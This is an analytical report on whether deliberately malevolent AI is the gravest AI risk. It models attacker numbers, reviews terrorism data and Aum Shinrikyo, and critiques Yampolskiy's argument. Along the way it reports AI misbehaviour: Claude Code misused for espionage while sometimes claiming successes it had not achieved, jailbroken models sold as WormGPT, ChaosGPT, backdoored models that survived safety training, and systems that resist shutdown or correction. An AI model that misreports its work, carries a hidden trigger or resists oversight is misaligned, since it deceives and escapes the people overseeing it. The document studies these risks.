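Suppose that *N* people have the means, and that each has a probability *p* of making an attempt in some period. Each person refrains with probability 1 − *p*. If they decide independently, they all refrain with probability (1 − *p*)^*N*, so the chance of at least one attempt is 1 − (1 − *p*)^*N*. Torres's example of the 500 buttons uses the same calculation for accidents. With *p* at one in 10,000, the results are:

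| People with the means (*N*) | Chance of at least one attempt |
|---|---|
| 1,000 | 9.5% |
| 10,000 | 63% |
| 100,000 | 99.995% |

Sotos (2017), in *Biotechnology and the lifetime of technical civilizations*, used this to forecast how long a civilisation would last. If *E* people or organisations can each end civilisation, and each has a chance *P* of doing so in any year, the civilisation has an even chance of surviving for about 0.7/(*E* × *P*) years. Sotos estimated *E* for a future biological weapon by counting the people who had published at least five papers on genetic techniques between 2008 and 2015, which came to about 180,000. *On the Unimportance of Superintelligence* (2021) uses that number with a *P* of one in a million, which gives a median survival time of 3.8 years. If an attack also required a lot of money, so that only 2,755 entities could carry it out, the median would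 rise to 251 years.

These results depend on strong assumptions. In Sotos's model the weapon never fails, so the first person to use it ends civilisation. If each attempt instead succeeds with probability *s*, the chance of at least one success is 1 − (1 − *ps*)^*N*. With 100,000 capable people, *p* at one in 10,000 and *s* at one in 1,000, somebody will almost certainly try, but the chance that anybody succeeds is only about 1%.

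The conclusion that an attempt is nearly certain also depends on knowing *p*, the chance that any one capable person makes an attempt. Suppose we have no idea how capable people would behave, and so treat *p* as equally likely to be one in 10,000 or one in 100 million. With 100,000 capable people, the chance of an attempt is then about 50%. Adding more people raises it only slowly, because if the lower figure is correct, the chance is only 1% even with a million people.

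Bostrom estimates that halving the residual would cut the risk from such technologies by only 5% or 10%. We do not know how many attackers it would take to devastate civilisation with some future invention. The number could be anywhere from one to many thousands, and Bostrom treats each order of magnitude as about equally likely. Halving the residual reduces it by 0.3 of an order of magnitude, which would prevent devastation in about 10% of cases if the uncertainty spans three orders of magnitude, and 5% if it spans six.

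Others hope to shrink the group by more than half. In *Metatechnological mapping and the Ye Wenjie effect*, Ćirković objects to treating the residual as a fixed set of people and proposes that totalitarian rule and ideology radicalise a significant fraction of its members. He names the effect after an astrophysicist in Liu Cixin's novel *The Three-Body Problem* who invites an alien invasion after Red Guards kill her father. A novel is not evidence of how often this happens, but Ćirković is surely right that *p* depends on how people live, so it could rise or fall even if technology did not change.

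### Whether the willing are also able

Multiplying the number of capable people by the proportion of willing people assumes that capability and willingness are independent. If capable people are a tenth as likely as others to attempt mass destruction, the expected number of attempts in the last row of the table falls from 10 to 1, and the chance of at least one attempt falls to 63%.

People with the laboratory skills to carry out a mass-casualty attack may be less likely to attempt one, because their training requires years of patience and getting along with colleagues, and gives them a career to lose. In an essay quoted in Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026), Dario Amodei, head of the AI company Anthropic, describes most individual bad actors as disturbed and unpredictable. He concludes that the unskilled ones may have the most to gain from AI that makes killing easier. But he acknowledges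 evidence that many terrorists are relatively well educated, so a lack of schooling cannot explain why mass-casualty attacks are so rare.

People who want to end civilisation can also acquire the ability to do it. Sotos considers somebody who learns the necessary skills specifically for that purpose. That person's *P* is 1, and one such person is enough to reduce the predicted survival time to zero. The population average can't be used to estimate this person's *P*, because he joined the capable group intending to act.

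For tasks too big for one person, the attacker also needs accomplices. Kallenborn and Ackerman (2023), in *Existential Terrorism*, accept that among eight billion people a handful will want to exterminate humanity, but they are reassured by the difficulty of doing it alone. Most members of a group must share its aim, and people who would join a terrorist cell for love, family loyalty or excitement are unlikely to help kill everyone. The group therefore needs an ideology that recommends destruction, and few ideologies do. AI could weaken this protection if it did the work of the missing accomplices, though Kallenborn and Ackerman do not discuss this.

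Sandberg and Nelson (2020), in *Who Should We Fear More*, modelled how ability and numbers trade off in biological attacks. An attacker has to complete a chain of steps, and powerful actors are more likely to succeed at each step but are much rarer than weak ones. In a simplified example, a powerful actor succeeds at each step with probability 0.95, a weak one succeeds with probability 0.5, and there are a hundred weak actors for every powerful one. If the attack takes ten steps, the powerful actor has about a 60% chance of success, and the expected number of successes among the hundred weak actors is about 0.1. If it takes two steps, the powerful actor's chance rises to about 90%, and the expected number of successes among the weak actors rises to 25.

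In the full model, too, the most likely perpetrator of an attack is a powerful actor, but this changes quickly as the number of steps falls. An AI system that took over several steps, or made the hardest ones easy, would shift the danger from states towards individuals, even if nobody's intentions changed.

### How often people attack

Terrorism data give some idea of how many people act on violent intentions. *How big are risks from non-state actors?* (rosehadshar, 2022) divides the average number of attacks per year in the Global Terrorism Database from 2010 to 2019 by the size of various populations.

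| Population | Attacks per year | Attacks per year per million people |
|---|---|---|
| World | 10,600 | 1.45 |
| The West | 274 | 0.30 |
| Northern Irish nationalists | 24.7 | 57 |
| Northern Irish unionists | 4.6 | 8 |
| US Republicans who think political violence is sometimes justified | 16.4 | 0.21 |
| US Democrats who think so | 2.2 | 0.04 |
| Active US environmentalists | 0.8 | 0.01 |

The groups are not directly comparable, as rosehadshar warns, because their definitions differ and some population figures come from a single survey. The database is also incomplete. But the rates differ so much that better data probably wouldn't make them equal. The rates also suggest that opinion polls are a poor guide to *p*, since tens of millions of Americans tell pollsters that political violence is sometimes justified and almost none of them commit any.

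These are counts of attacks, not attackers, so they give only a rough idea of *p*, but the usual illustrative values look high beside them. A probability of one in 10,000 per year is about 70 times the worldwide rate of terrorist attacks per person and 330 times the Western rate. *On the Unimportance of Superintelligence* applies a figure of one in a million to geneticists, which is about three times the Western rate for terrorist attacks of any kind. Sotos's *P* includes accidents and folly as well as malice, which is some reason for a higher number.

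At the Western rate, a group of 100,000 people would have about a 3% chance of producing a terrorist attack in any year, or 26% over a decade. Hardly any of those attacks would aim at mass death. Most terrorist attacks kill nobody, and political terrorists rarely want everyone dead. rosehadshar therefore expects attacks intended to kill everyone to be far rarer, but gives no figure.

For smaller harms, *p* is much higher. Bostrom notes that some malicious hackers have shut down city services to extort money. He thinks many fewer people would use a nuclear weapon, though some of their motives might be similar. The number of malevolent actors therefore depends on the harm. Thousands of people already commit computer fraud, while the number who would knowingly start a plague may be close to zero.

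### Could terrorists destroy humanity?

Kallenborn and Ackerman, who study terrorism and unconventional weapons, asked whether any terrorist could actually kill everyone or bring down civilisation worldwide. The ideologies that they thought could motivate a group to try largely match Torres's: apocalyptic belief, extreme environmentalism and strong negative utilitarianism. They then considered three ways in which terrorists might bring about such a catastrophe:

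- In an existential attack, terrorists cause the catastrophe themselves, for example with an engineered germ, or trick states into a nuclear war.
- Existential spoilers sabotage a measure that would have prevented some other catastrophe. A sympathiser inside NASA might disable a mission to deflect an asteroid.
- Systemic harm is a side effect. A lesser attack might divert money from other dangers or provoke a reckless response.

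The attack requires extraordinary skill. The other two kinds may need only modest skill but require exceptional timing, since sabotaging an asteroid mission does nothing unless an asteroid is coming. Kallenborn and Ackerman conclude that the likelihood of terrorists causing such harm is "extremely low, at least in the near to medium term". This is their preliminary judgement, not a calculated probability.

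They reason that nobody can yet use a superintelligence for terror because none exists. Once one did, the risk would depend on what it took to build another. A system that required a huge data centre would be out of reach of most terrorists, unless a radicalised computer scientist already worked there, but one that ran on a laptop would be within their reach. They also describe a government that hurries to hunt down terrorists, removes the safeguards from its own superintelligence to do so, and then loses control of it. The terrorists would then have made AI more dangerous without building or stealing any.

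### Aum Shinrikyo

The best-known attempt by an apocalyptic group came from Aum Shinrikyo, led by Shoko Asahara. The group turned to violence after failing to win seats in the Japanese parliament, and sought chemical, biological and nuclear weapons, as well as a device for causing earthquakes. On 20 March 1995 its members released the nerve agent sarin on the Tokyo subway, killing thirteen people and injuring thousands.

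Few terrorist groups have been better equipped than Aum Shinrikyo. The standard study of its weapons programme, by Richard Danzig and colleagues for the Center for a New American Security, describes a rich organisation with its own buildings and laboratories, and with trained chemists and biologists among its believers. The police left it largely alone for years. It still failed repeatedly. Its biological attacks killed nobody, and the anthrax it released in 1993 was a harmless vaccine strain. It spent a fortune on a sarin factory that never reached its planned output. It had more success with smaller quantities, killing eight people in Matsumoto in 1994, but the sarin it used in Tokyo was impure and hastily made.

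Aum had money, scientists, time and a willingness to kill, but still fell far short of its aims. Much of its trouble came from practical knowledge its scientists lacked, and from having to work in secret with whichever experts happened to believe in Asahara. A capable AI adviser might supply at least some of the missing knowledge and expertise. Aum's failure is therefore somewhat reassuring about groups that have to rely on their own members, but less so about groups that can get expertise elsewhere.

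Aum may not have belonged to the apocalyptic residual. According to Kallenborn and Ackerman, Asahara came to believe that the cult must start the coming apocalypse, from which he would emerge as a new Christ. The sociologist Mark Juergensmeyer, who interviewed members after the attack, concluded instead that they expected outsiders to start a nuclear war, and hoped to survive it and hold power in Japan (reported in FJehn 2026, *Who shapes global risk?*). On either account, they wanted to survive. Other groups may also talk of doom without wanting it. FJehn cites research on how terrorist groups such as the Islamic State use apocalyptic language to recruit and to keep members through hard times, so counting the residual by its rhetoric would overstate its size.

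In 2023 Kallenborn and Ackerman knew of no violent group that had openly adopted strong negative utilitarianism. Two years later a man bombed a fertility clinic in Palm Springs, California. FJehn connects the attack with efilism, a movement whose followers hold that it would be better if no living thing existed. The blast killed the bomber and injured several people. US prosecutors said he had asked an AI chatbot about explosives. He was one man with a conventional bomb, but the attack shows that the view is no longer confined to philosophy journals.

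### The 2016 list in practice

Of the eleven kinds of builder on Pistono and Yampolskiy's list, armies have most clearly made harmful AI on purpose. In Ukraine, both sides fly attack drones that can finish a strike on their own if jamming cuts the link to the pilot, and Israel's army has acknowledged using a program called the Gospel to recommend targets in Gaza. The armies in Ukraine build some of their drones and adapt many others from civilian models.

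Governments also build their own tools and use existing ones. Police in Xinjiang, in western China, use the Integrated Joint Operations Platform, which combines data about residents and picks out people for investigation. Human Rights Watch took apart its mobile app in 2019 and documented how it worked. The US Justice Department said in 2024 that employees of RT, the Russian state broadcaster, had developed AI-assisted software for running fake American accounts on social media. OpenAI has reported several times since 2024 that other propagandists have used ChatGPT.

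The clearest case of repurposing by a state became public in November 2025, when Anthropic described an espionage campaign by a group it calls GTG-1002 and believes is sponsored by the Chinese state. The hackers used Claude Code, Anthropic's ordinary programming assistant, against about thirty organisations and broke into a few of them. Anthropic estimated that the AI did 80% to 90% of the work. The hackers had given it a false purpose for the work, and it sometimes reported successes it had not achieved. They were users of AI rather than makers of it, since they neither built a new model nor retrained the existing one. The account comes from Anthropic, which sells Claude Code, and outsiders could check little of it.

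Criminals have tried to buy malevolent AI, with mixed results. In July 2023 the security company SlashNext found a chatbot called WormGPT on sale to fraudsters. Its seller said it had no ethical limits and was based on GPT-J, a free model from 2021. In 2025 the security company Cato Networks reported that two later products with the same name were xAI's Grok and Mistral's Mixtral, both general-purpose models, with instructions to ignore their restrictions. A more capable criminal used Anthropic's ordinary coding tool, Claude Code, to steal data from at least 17 organisations and demand ransoms, the company reported in August 2025.

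ChaosGPT is the nearest thing to a film villain's machine. In April 2023 an anonymous person took Auto-GPT, a free program that keeps a language model working towards a goal, and gave it several goals, including destroying humanity. It searched the web for powerful weapons, tried to recruit another AI agent and posted threats on Twitter. Nothing came of it. Although the goal could hardly have been worse, the person who set it probably meant it as a stunt. If so, ChaosGPT resembles the harmful model in a sealed laboratory.

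Researchers have openly built models of that kind. In 2024 Anthropic published an experiment in which its staff trained language models to behave normally until a certain cue appeared and then to write insecure code. They wanted to learn whether standard safety training would remove the behaviour, and often it did not. These safety researchers deliberately built a harmful system, but nothing suggests they had the motive that the 2016 list attributes to safety researchers.

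The table below matches the eleven entries with the best-documented cases made public by the end of 2025. "Nothing found" means that no well-documented case is publicly known, though someone may have tried.

| Entry | Purpose-built | Repurposed | Nothing found |
|---|---|---|---|
| Military | Self-guiding attack drones; the Gospel | Civilian drones in Ukraine | |
| Governments | The Xinjiang police platform; RT's software for fake accounts | Claude Code (GTG-1002); ChatGPT for propaganda | |
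| Corporations | | | No AI system made to destroy competitors |
| Villains | ChaosGPT, probably a stunt | The language model inside ChaosGPT | No serious attempt to take over the world |
| Black hats | WormGPT, in its seller's description | Grok and Mixtral, sold as WormGPT | |
| Doomsday cults | | A chatbot, by the Palm Springs bomber, who acted without a cult | No cult with an AI system of its own |
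| The depressed | | | No AI system built for suicide |
| Psychopaths | | | No case that turns on this diagnosis |
| Criminals | WormGPT, as above | Claude Code, for extortion | |
| AI risk deniers | | | No deliberate case, since any harm would be accidental |
| AI safety researchers | Models with hidden harmful behaviour, for study | | No case of building one to secure funding |

People who want money or information mainly use existing systems. Thieves and spies want a competent assistant, and the best assistants are commercial products. They build their own, or pay someone who claims to have built one, only when the commercial product refuses to help. States want control or victory and have the budgets to build their own systems, which they do when they need something no ordinary product does, such as killing at a distance or watching a whole province. The most frightening entries on the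 2016 list come from the wish to destroy for its own sake, but the only cases with that motive are one apparent stunt and one man who asked a chatbot questions.

Repurposed systems probably make up a smaller share of cases than the evidence suggests. Anthropic and OpenAI can see how people use their products, and they publish some of what they find. A group that runs a modified model on its own computers leaves no record with either company. Governments also keep their weapons secret, so the evidence on purpose-built systems is likely less complete than the evidence on repurposed ones.

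### What failed attempts can say about the future

The number of successful attacks in the past depends on how many people were willing to try and how likely each was to succeed, so very different numbers of attackers can produce the same record. For example, a group of 10,000 would-be destroyers, each with a one-in-a-million chance, and a group of ten, each with a one-in-a-thousand chance, can both expect 0.01 successes, so in either case there would almost certainly be none. If better technology then gave every attacker a one-in-ten chance, the first group could expect 1,000 successes and the second only one.

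Informed people disagree about how many such actors there are. *How I think about catastrophic biological risk part II*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, calls past bioterrorism "extremely rare and fortunately wimpy" and attributes this mostly to the limits of technology. On this view, many people would cause a catastrophe if they could, and AI might help them do it. Kallenborn and Ackerman's point about groups and ideologies supports a smaller number. The low rates of terrorist violence also support a smaller number, but only weakly, because they reflect choices among the weapons available, and someone who has never planted a bomb might still use a weapon that took less effort.

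The absence of a catastrophe so far is weak evidence that the risk is low. Even if the yearly risk were about 5.8%, there would be a 5% chance of fifty years without a single success. The evidence is weaker still for extinction, since nobody would be alive to record a success. Kallenborn and Ackerman add that failed attempts may mislead us about successful ones, which might look quite different, but they think we can still learn from the failures which obstacles a would-be destroyer must avoid.

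Past attacks are a reasonable guide to motives, which change slowly, but a poor guide to success rates, which depend on the tools available. Aum's failures point to specific obstacles, such as missing practical skill and a shortage of trustworthy experts, and researchers can test how much each new AI system helps overcome them. Test results for a 2023 chatbot are little guide to the help available from an agent that can carry out most of an espionage campaign two years later.

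Powerful institutions need separate treatment because lack of means has not held them back. FJehn argues that most of today's catastrophic risk comes from these institutions rather than from apocalyptic sects, and notes that two countries hold almost 90% of all nuclear weapons. Such institutions accept some risk of catastrophe for profit or advantage. A forecast based on past failures would not apply to them, because the drones and surveillance systems in the table already work.

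## The argument that intentional design is the most dangerous pathway

The drones and surveillance platforms that states use today do serious harm, but nobody expects them to end civilisation. Yampolskiy had worse machines in mind in 2015 when he called deliberately malevolent design the most important problem in AI safety, ahead of every kind of accident. His reasoning takes up only a few sentences, and Pistono and Yampolskiy added to it a year later. Put in order, it runs:

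1. Someone who sets out to build a harmful AI can include every unsafe feature that could arise by mistake.
2. The worst deliberate system is therefore at least as bad as the worst accidental one.
3. A deliberately harmful system is also the hardest to defend against, because its maker will protect it.
4. Deliberate malevolence is therefore the most important problem in AI safety.

Yampolskiy thought it "easy to see" that a malevolent AI would be both the most dangerous kind and the hardest to stop, and he derived both claims from the first step. The point about the maker protecting the system comes from 2016, when he and Pistono predicted that anyone who released such a system would give it a "sophisticated self-defense module" against researchers who tried to neutralise it.

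The critics Yampolskiy calls "AI risk deniers" argue that the predicted dangers are side effects of how a system is implemented and may never appear in the systems people build. He thought this criticism could not apply to an AI that is dangerous by design.

### What a deliberate designer can include

The first step is nearly a truism about programs, since a malicious programmer can type anything a careless one can. The second step follows from the first. If every system that could come about by mistake could also be built on purpose, then the most harmful system somebody could build on purpose is at least as harmful as the most harmful one that could come about by mistake.

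The designer can include any one of these features, but not all of them together. Yampolskiy's list of faults includes a system that checks its facts so obsessively that it never finishes its mission, and "wireheading", in which a system tampers with its own reward signal and so scores perfectly without doing anything. A weapon with both faults would do little harm. This doesn't weaken the argument, because a malicious designer only has to match the single worst accidental system.

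A bigger problem is that *M* and *D* concern different builders. The most powerful accidents will come from whoever builds the most powerful systems, at present a few rich companies, while deliberate catastrophes will come from whoever happens to be malevolent. A cult with a million dollars cannot build on purpose what a leading company could build by mistake, so the worst system it could build may be much less harmful than the company's worst accident. The first step is true of humanity as a whole, but it is true of a particular malevolent builder only if that builder has the resources of a leading developer, as a major state or a thief with a stolen model might.

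The argument also fits written programs better than trained ones. Developers of current AI systems train a network on data and then find out what it does, and some of its dispositions may go unnoticed. A malicious designer can't choose to include a flaw that nobody has discovered. He could repeat the same training and get the same flaw by luck, which would technically keep *M* inside *D*, but he would not have designed the flaw.

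Yampolskiy changed the wording in his June 2016 article for The Conversation. He wrote that an AI made dangerous on purpose is "just as likely" to have every other kind of safety problem too, and that the results will "probably" be the worst of all. "Probably" is more cautious than the original, but "just as likely" is a claim about frequency, while the 2015 paper's claim was only about possibility. He may mean that a malevolent builder makes the ordinary number of mistakes and adds intended harm to them. That is plausible and makes for a better argument. If it is right, a malevolent system will on average do more damage than an equally capable system built without malice, and the comparison no longer depends on the worst case.

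### Worst cases and expected harm

Even the better version compares one system with another. It leaves out how often each kind will occur, and without that nobody can say which is the more important problem. The usual way to combine frequency and severity is to multiply them, which gives the expected harm. The numbers in this table are invented for illustration:

| Invented case | Chance | Severity | Expected harm |
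|---|---|---|---|
| Accident | 5% | 100 | 5 |
| Deliberate catastrophe | 0.1% | 300 | 0.3 |

The deliberate catastrophe is three times as bad if it happens, and yet the accident has almost 17 times the expected harm. Write *p* for the chance of each case and *s* for its severity, with *D* for deliberate and *A* for accidental. The deliberate case ranks higher only if *p*(D) × *s*(D) is greater than *p*(A) × *s*(A), or equivalently if

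*s*(D) / *s*(A) > *p*(A) / *p*(D).

The ratio of severities has to exceed the inverse ratio of the probabilities. The accident in the table is 50 times as likely as the deliberate catastrophe, so the deliberate catastrophe would have to be more than 50 times as severe, with a score above 5,000. Or, if its severity stayed at 300, its probability would have to be above about 1.7%.

Neither paper estimates these probabilities, and ten years later nobody else has good estimates either. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), a review of the evidence by an international panel of experts, considers people who might design or instruct an AI system to undermine human control, either out of malice or because they believe humans should have less control over AI. But it describes significant uncertainty about how common these motives are and whether people who have them could direct future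 systems to do this. As the previous section found, counts of past attackers do not resolve this uncertainty.

One can also argue for the same ranking from timing, without appealing to worst cases. *Loss of Alignment is not the High-Order Bit for AI Risk*, a post on an internet forum, starts from an estimate by the Future Fund, a philanthropic organisation. The fund gave a 15% chance that humanity would go extinct or lose most of its potential through loss of control of AI, if artificial general intelligence arrived by 2070. The post objects that this estimate assumes humanity first survives the deliberate misuse of AI. Somebody could direct a system weaker than a superintelligence to do great harm well before any system is capable enough to do comparable harm through misalignment. The author thinks the true figure for misalignment is "well below 5%". Lowering the estimate from 15% to less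 than 5% requires less than a one-in-three chance that humanity reaches the later danger and that the danger still exists. The author suggests that a catastrophe, a worldwide moratorium, or safety methods that solve both problems could intervene, among other things.

Commenters on the post found the weak point in the timing argument. The earlier harm prevents the later one only if it is itself existential, or at least bad enough to stop AI research, and one commenter did not see how a system short of superintelligence could cause that much harm. The author replied that a person who told each new model to become superintelligent and destroy humanity would surely cause a catastrophe sooner than someone giving innocent instructions. The commenter agreed that this might be true, but thought the gap would be so short that preventing the deliberate catastrophe would leave hardly any extra time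 to solve the control problem. The timing argument is therefore strongest for harms well short of extinction, where a head start of several years is easy to believe.

A problem's importance also depends on how much people can do about it. With the invented numbers above, halving the risk of an accident would prevent 2.5 units of expected harm, about eight times as much as removing the deliberate risk altogether. The third step of the argument, that malevolent systems are the hardest to defend against, also partly counts against the conclusion, because if it is true, a given amount of research will reduce the deliberate risk by less.

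### Whether sceptics have an answer

Yampolskiy is right about the particular criticism he describes. Sceptics who expect careful engineers to remove dangerous side effects are assuming that the engineers want a safe system. Testing won't make a cyber weapon harmless, because its developers test it to make sure it can do harm.

But many sceptics don't believe that machines will become capable enough to threaten humanity, and designing a machine to be malevolent doesn't make it more capable. Yampolskiy concludes that sceptics cannot undermine AI safety as "a significant subfield of cybersecurity". That is true, but the threat from ordinary computer viruses would be enough to justify such a subfield.

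Michael Nielsen makes a related point more convincingly in *ASI existential risk* (2025), where ASI means artificial superintelligence. Nielsen thinks many people find a machine rebellion implausible and so wrongly dismiss the whole danger. He argues that the central issue is the power such machines would confer, whether humans or the machines wield it. A superintelligence would speed up science, which might lead to what he calls a "recipe for ruin", a cheap and simple technology that could kill most of humanity. His first example is a cultist who asks for help with a virus that spreads like measles and kills like Ebola. He does not claim that human villains are a greater danger than rogue machines, though, and he complains that readers keep thinking he does.

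Nielsen also presents what he considers the sceptics' best reply, which is that society will handle these dangers as they come up, as it has handled most others. Governments can control the equipment that makes DNA, laboratories can screen the sequences people order, and the police can watch for plots, all with help from friendly AI. He expects this to work well in the short term but fears that capabilities may later jump faster than institutions can adapt. He recalls that Admiral William Leahy, speaking as an expert in explosives, assured President Truman that the atomic bomb would never go off. The anecdote shows that an expert can miss a sudden advance, but not that AI will advance suddenly. Whether the sceptics have a good answer to AI that is dangerous by design depends on how fast the technology improves compared with the defences.

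### Whether malice makes a superintelligence any worse

The most damaging objection to the argument comes from people who are at least as worried about AI as Yampolskiy. They think a misaligned superintelligence would kill everyone without any malice, in which case a malevolent one could hardly do worse. Eliezer Yudkowsky gave the classic statement of this view in a 2008 chapter that Pistono and Yampolskiy cite, where he wrote that the AI neither hates you nor loves you, but you are made of atoms that it can use for something else.

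*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) explains how catastrophic behaviour can arise without malevolent intention. A system with a task to complete may do better with more resources, more freedom of action and nobody able to switch it off, so it may seek these things even though it doesn't value them for their own sake. The paper adds that a capable AI won't necessarily seek power, since that depends on the system and its constraints.

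Yampolskiy's own table lists mistakes that end as badly as any of its deliberate acts. Under mistakes, he writes that an AI might kill people to protect itself, to prevent anyone from developing competing AIs, or to simplify its model of the world, which human psychology overcomplicates. *D* may contain *M*, but if both contain extinction and nothing is worse than extinction, their worst cases are equally bad. The weaker claim that deliberate design is at least as bad would be true, but it would give nobody a reason to worry more about malice than about mistakes.

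Malice could still make extinction more likely. Let *q* be the chance that a superintelligence built by well-meaning people would kill everyone. A malevolent builder can raise that chance to at most 1, so malice adds at most 1 − *q*. If *q* is 0.1, malice could add up to 0.9, provided the builder can reliably instil the goal he wants, which the next section examines. If *q* is 0.99, it adds no more than 0.01. The danger of malevolent builders should therefore matter more to people who think accidents are unlikely to kill everyone than to people who expect them to. Yampolskiy is now in the second group, with an estimate above 99%.

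The other possible reply is that malice could lead to outcomes for humans that indifference would not. Pistono and Yampolskiy end their paper with ten things a malevolent superintelligence might do, in what they call a subjective order from least to most damaging. The right-hand column of this table gives this report's assessment of whether a system indifferent to humans would have a reason to do the same.

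| | Outcome | Would an indifferent system have a reason? |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Takes over resources such as money, land, water and computers, and monopolises them | Yes, if it could use them |
| 2 | Takes control of governments, corporations, professional societies and charities | Yes, as a means |
| 3 | Reveals information hazards, meaning true information that is dangerous to spread | Seldom, except perhaps as a distraction |
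| 4 | Sets up total surveillance, including of people's thoughts | Yes, to notice anyone who might interfere |
| 5 | Forces everyone to have a brain implant through which it can override their minds | Possibly, to prevent interference |
| 6 | Enslaves humanity, for example in concentration camps or by freezing people | Only if living people were useful, or easier to confine than to kill |
| 7 | Tortures humanity, perhaps endlessly with the help of simulated people | Hardly ever |
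| 8 | Kills everyone ("specicide") | Yes, if people were in the way |
| 9 | Destroys or permanently changes the planet, the solar system or even the universe | Yes, as a side effect of using the material |
| 10 | Does something worse that nobody has thought of | Unknown |

An indifferent machine might kill people for their atoms, but it would rarely have a reason to keep them alive and torture them. Lasting subjugation also makes more sense if somebody wants it, such as a dictator who needs subjects.

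Neither outcome requires malice, however. Yampolskiy himself imagines an AI told to protect humanity that becomes an overly strict parent and leaves people no free will. A mistake can also produce a system that aims at the opposite of what its makers want. In 2019 OpenAI researchers described a coding error that had reversed the sign of the score on which they were training a language model. Human raters had given their lowest marks to sexually explicit text, so while the researchers slept, the model learned to write nothing else. The same error in a superintelligence whose score was human happiness could make it as cruel as one designed to cause suffering.

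In Lex Fridman Podcast's *Transcript for Roman Yampolskiy* (June 2024), Yampolskiy suggested that a malevolent person might use AI to torture all of humanity for as long as possible, and might cure ageing first so that death brought no relief. Fridman, the interviewer, questioned whether anyone would want this, since the great evildoers of history mostly thought they were doing good and caused suffering as a side effect. Yampolskiy answered that some people lack empathy, and that school shooters would kill millions if they had better weapons. That may be true, but school shooters want to kill people, so the example supports a fear of extinction much better than a fear of endless torture. Sadists would have been a better example, although probably few of them want to cause suffering on this scale.

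Pistono and Yampolskiy rank extinction as worse than torture because it "can't be undone". That distinction holds if the torture might end. Survivors of even a terrible tyranny can rebuild, and extinction also rules out everyone who would have lived later. But the torture they describe may be infinitely long, which can't be undone either. Most people would surely choose death over suffering forever. Yampolskiy's shorter list for The Conversation keeps the same order, with extinction last and torture just before it.

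Other parts of the ranking are odd too. It treats a monopoly over water as the least damaging outcome, though one could kill huge numbers of people. It ends with an unknown outcome, which can't be ranked by severity because something nobody has thought of could be mild.

If torture is worse than extinction, the argument from malice regains some of its force, because a deliberate catastrophe could then be worse than the typical fatal accident. With the invented probabilities from before, and accidental extinction given a severity of 100, the deliberate outcome would have to be more than fifty times as bad as extinction for malice to carry the greater expected harm. Some people would say that endless torture is that bad. If it is counted as infinitely bad, however, the arithmetic can no longer compare the two pathways, because any nonzero chance of it, including the chance that a misplaced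 minus sign causes it by accident, gives an infinite expected harm.

### Defending against a system with a hostile maker

An honest company that finds its system is dangerous usually wants to help. It can switch the system off, explain how it works and warn its customers. OpenAI published an account of the attack on Hugging Face and let outside reviewers study its agents' reasoning. A cult would have done neither, and its programmers would have removed the off switch and prepared for the investigators. This is the best reason to think that a malevolent system is harder to stop than an equally capable one that is dangerous by accident.

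The Anthropic experiment described in the previous section offers some support for this argument, since standard safety training often failed to remove the hidden bad behaviour. Pistono and Yampolskiy hoped that safety researchers might one day repair a malevolent AI and make it friendly. The experiment suggests that the researchers would at least need better tools than standard safety training.

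The advantage of having a hostile maker shrinks as systems become more capable. Yampolskiy warns that a system with a design mistake will resist repair or shutdown unless its makers have explicitly built it not to. A superintelligence that resists correction doesn't need a hostile maker to defend it, and a friendly maker might be able to do little to stop it. Malevolent builders also have to hide, so their system has to get into businesses through persuasion or hacking, whereas an honest company's system may already be running in thousands of them when its fault appears.

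Yampolskiy thought little could be done about deliberate dangers once AI was widespread. The two papers do discuss several remedies besides criminalizing the creation of malevolent AI, which a later section covers.

The most ambitious proposal is to build a good superintelligence first. Some writers had suggested that it could become a "singleton", a single power that no rival can challenge, and stop anyone from building a malevolent one later. Yampolskiy allowed that this might work but considered it very likely to fail. A malevolent system might arrive first and block the benevolent ones. Any singleton might also be unable to prevent every rival project, and a war between AIs could be extremely dangerous for the people caught between them. Nielsen also objects that aligning one system does not stop other people from building their own, unless whoever controls the aligned one gains totalitarian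 dominance. To guarantee that no laboratory was building a malevolent AI, a singleton would have to watch more or less every large computer and the people who use them, which is uncomfortably close to the second and fourth outcomes in the table.

The 2016 paper gives more space to an oversight board. A team of AI experts would examine each research proposal and decide whether it was ordinary AI or might lead to artificial general intelligence, much as governments have restricted human cloning and biological weapons. Pistono and Yampolskiy thought a global board was very unlikely to stop such research altogether but would at least slow it down. They also described how a malevolent group could defeat it. The group could spread doubt about the dangers, as others have done over climate change and evolution, so that the public believes experts disagree when they don't. Or it could bribe, flatter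 or threaten the government of one very small country into staying out of the treaty, since a single exception would be enough.

That second plan was more alarming in 2016 than it is now. It assumes that a builder mainly lacks a willing government, but training a leading model now also takes enormous numbers of specialised chips, which a friendly micro-state would not supply. The board's more basic weakness is that it would screen for generality rather than malice. Cultists would not submit their proposals, so it would review only those of honest researchers. It could still help indirectly, because if honest researchers built fewer powerful systems, there would be fewer to steal.

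Pistono and Yampolskiy argue both for and against open source code. They first argue firmly for openness, citing Kerckhoffs' principle from cryptography, which holds that a system should stay secure even if the enemy knows everything about it except the key. They add that intelligence agencies have tampered with closed products, and that trade secrets, patents and "national security" would hide a malevolent project from inspection. They call the existence of proprietary software unethical, but admit that a worldwide ban is extremely unlikely. They then concede that if everyone can get the source code of a safe AI, people without much skill will be able to convert it into a malevolent one. They note that more people have historically fixed software than attacked it, but that terrorists and criminals still find new holes, and they consider the solution unclear. They welcomed the founding of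 OpenAI, then a new non-profit with pledges of over a billion dollars, as "a promising step", though OpenAI later kept its most capable models closed.

Kerckhoffs' principle doesn't fit this problem well. It applies to a lock, where publishing the design lets friendly experts find the flaws before a burglar does. With a powerful AI, the worry is what a malicious person could do with their own copy. When volunteers fix a flaw in open software, users who install the fix are safer, but someone who wants a dangerous AI won't install it. AI models are also harder to inspect than the software of 2016. An expert reading source code may spot a malicious line, but nobody can read a model's billions of weights that way.

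The evidence since then has mostly favoured the worry about openness. Nielsen reports that the biologist Kevin Esvelt spent only a few hundred dollars on further training to make a freely available model much more helpful with pandemic agents. A company that runs a closed model can notice abuse and close the account, as Anthropic did with the spies who used its coding tool, but nobody can recall a model that people have already downloaded. Defenders do have better models for a while than anyone who relies on free ones. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, estimated in late 2024 that the best open-weight models (those whose developers publish the weights) were about a year behind the best closed ones. In October 2025, using a different measure, it estimated an average lag of about three months. Defenders with a leading model can find a great many software flaws in three months,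 but that is probably too little time for every hospital and water company to install the repairs.

Yampolskiy told the Lex Fridman Podcast that defenders could keep up for a while, but that the area to defend is infinite and an attacker needs only one way in. However, a serious attack takes many steps, and a defender who detects any one of them may be able to stop the rest. Which side gains more from AI will probably differ between fields, since a company can repair software in an afternoon but nobody can repair the human immune system that quickly.

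### What Yampolskiy has said since
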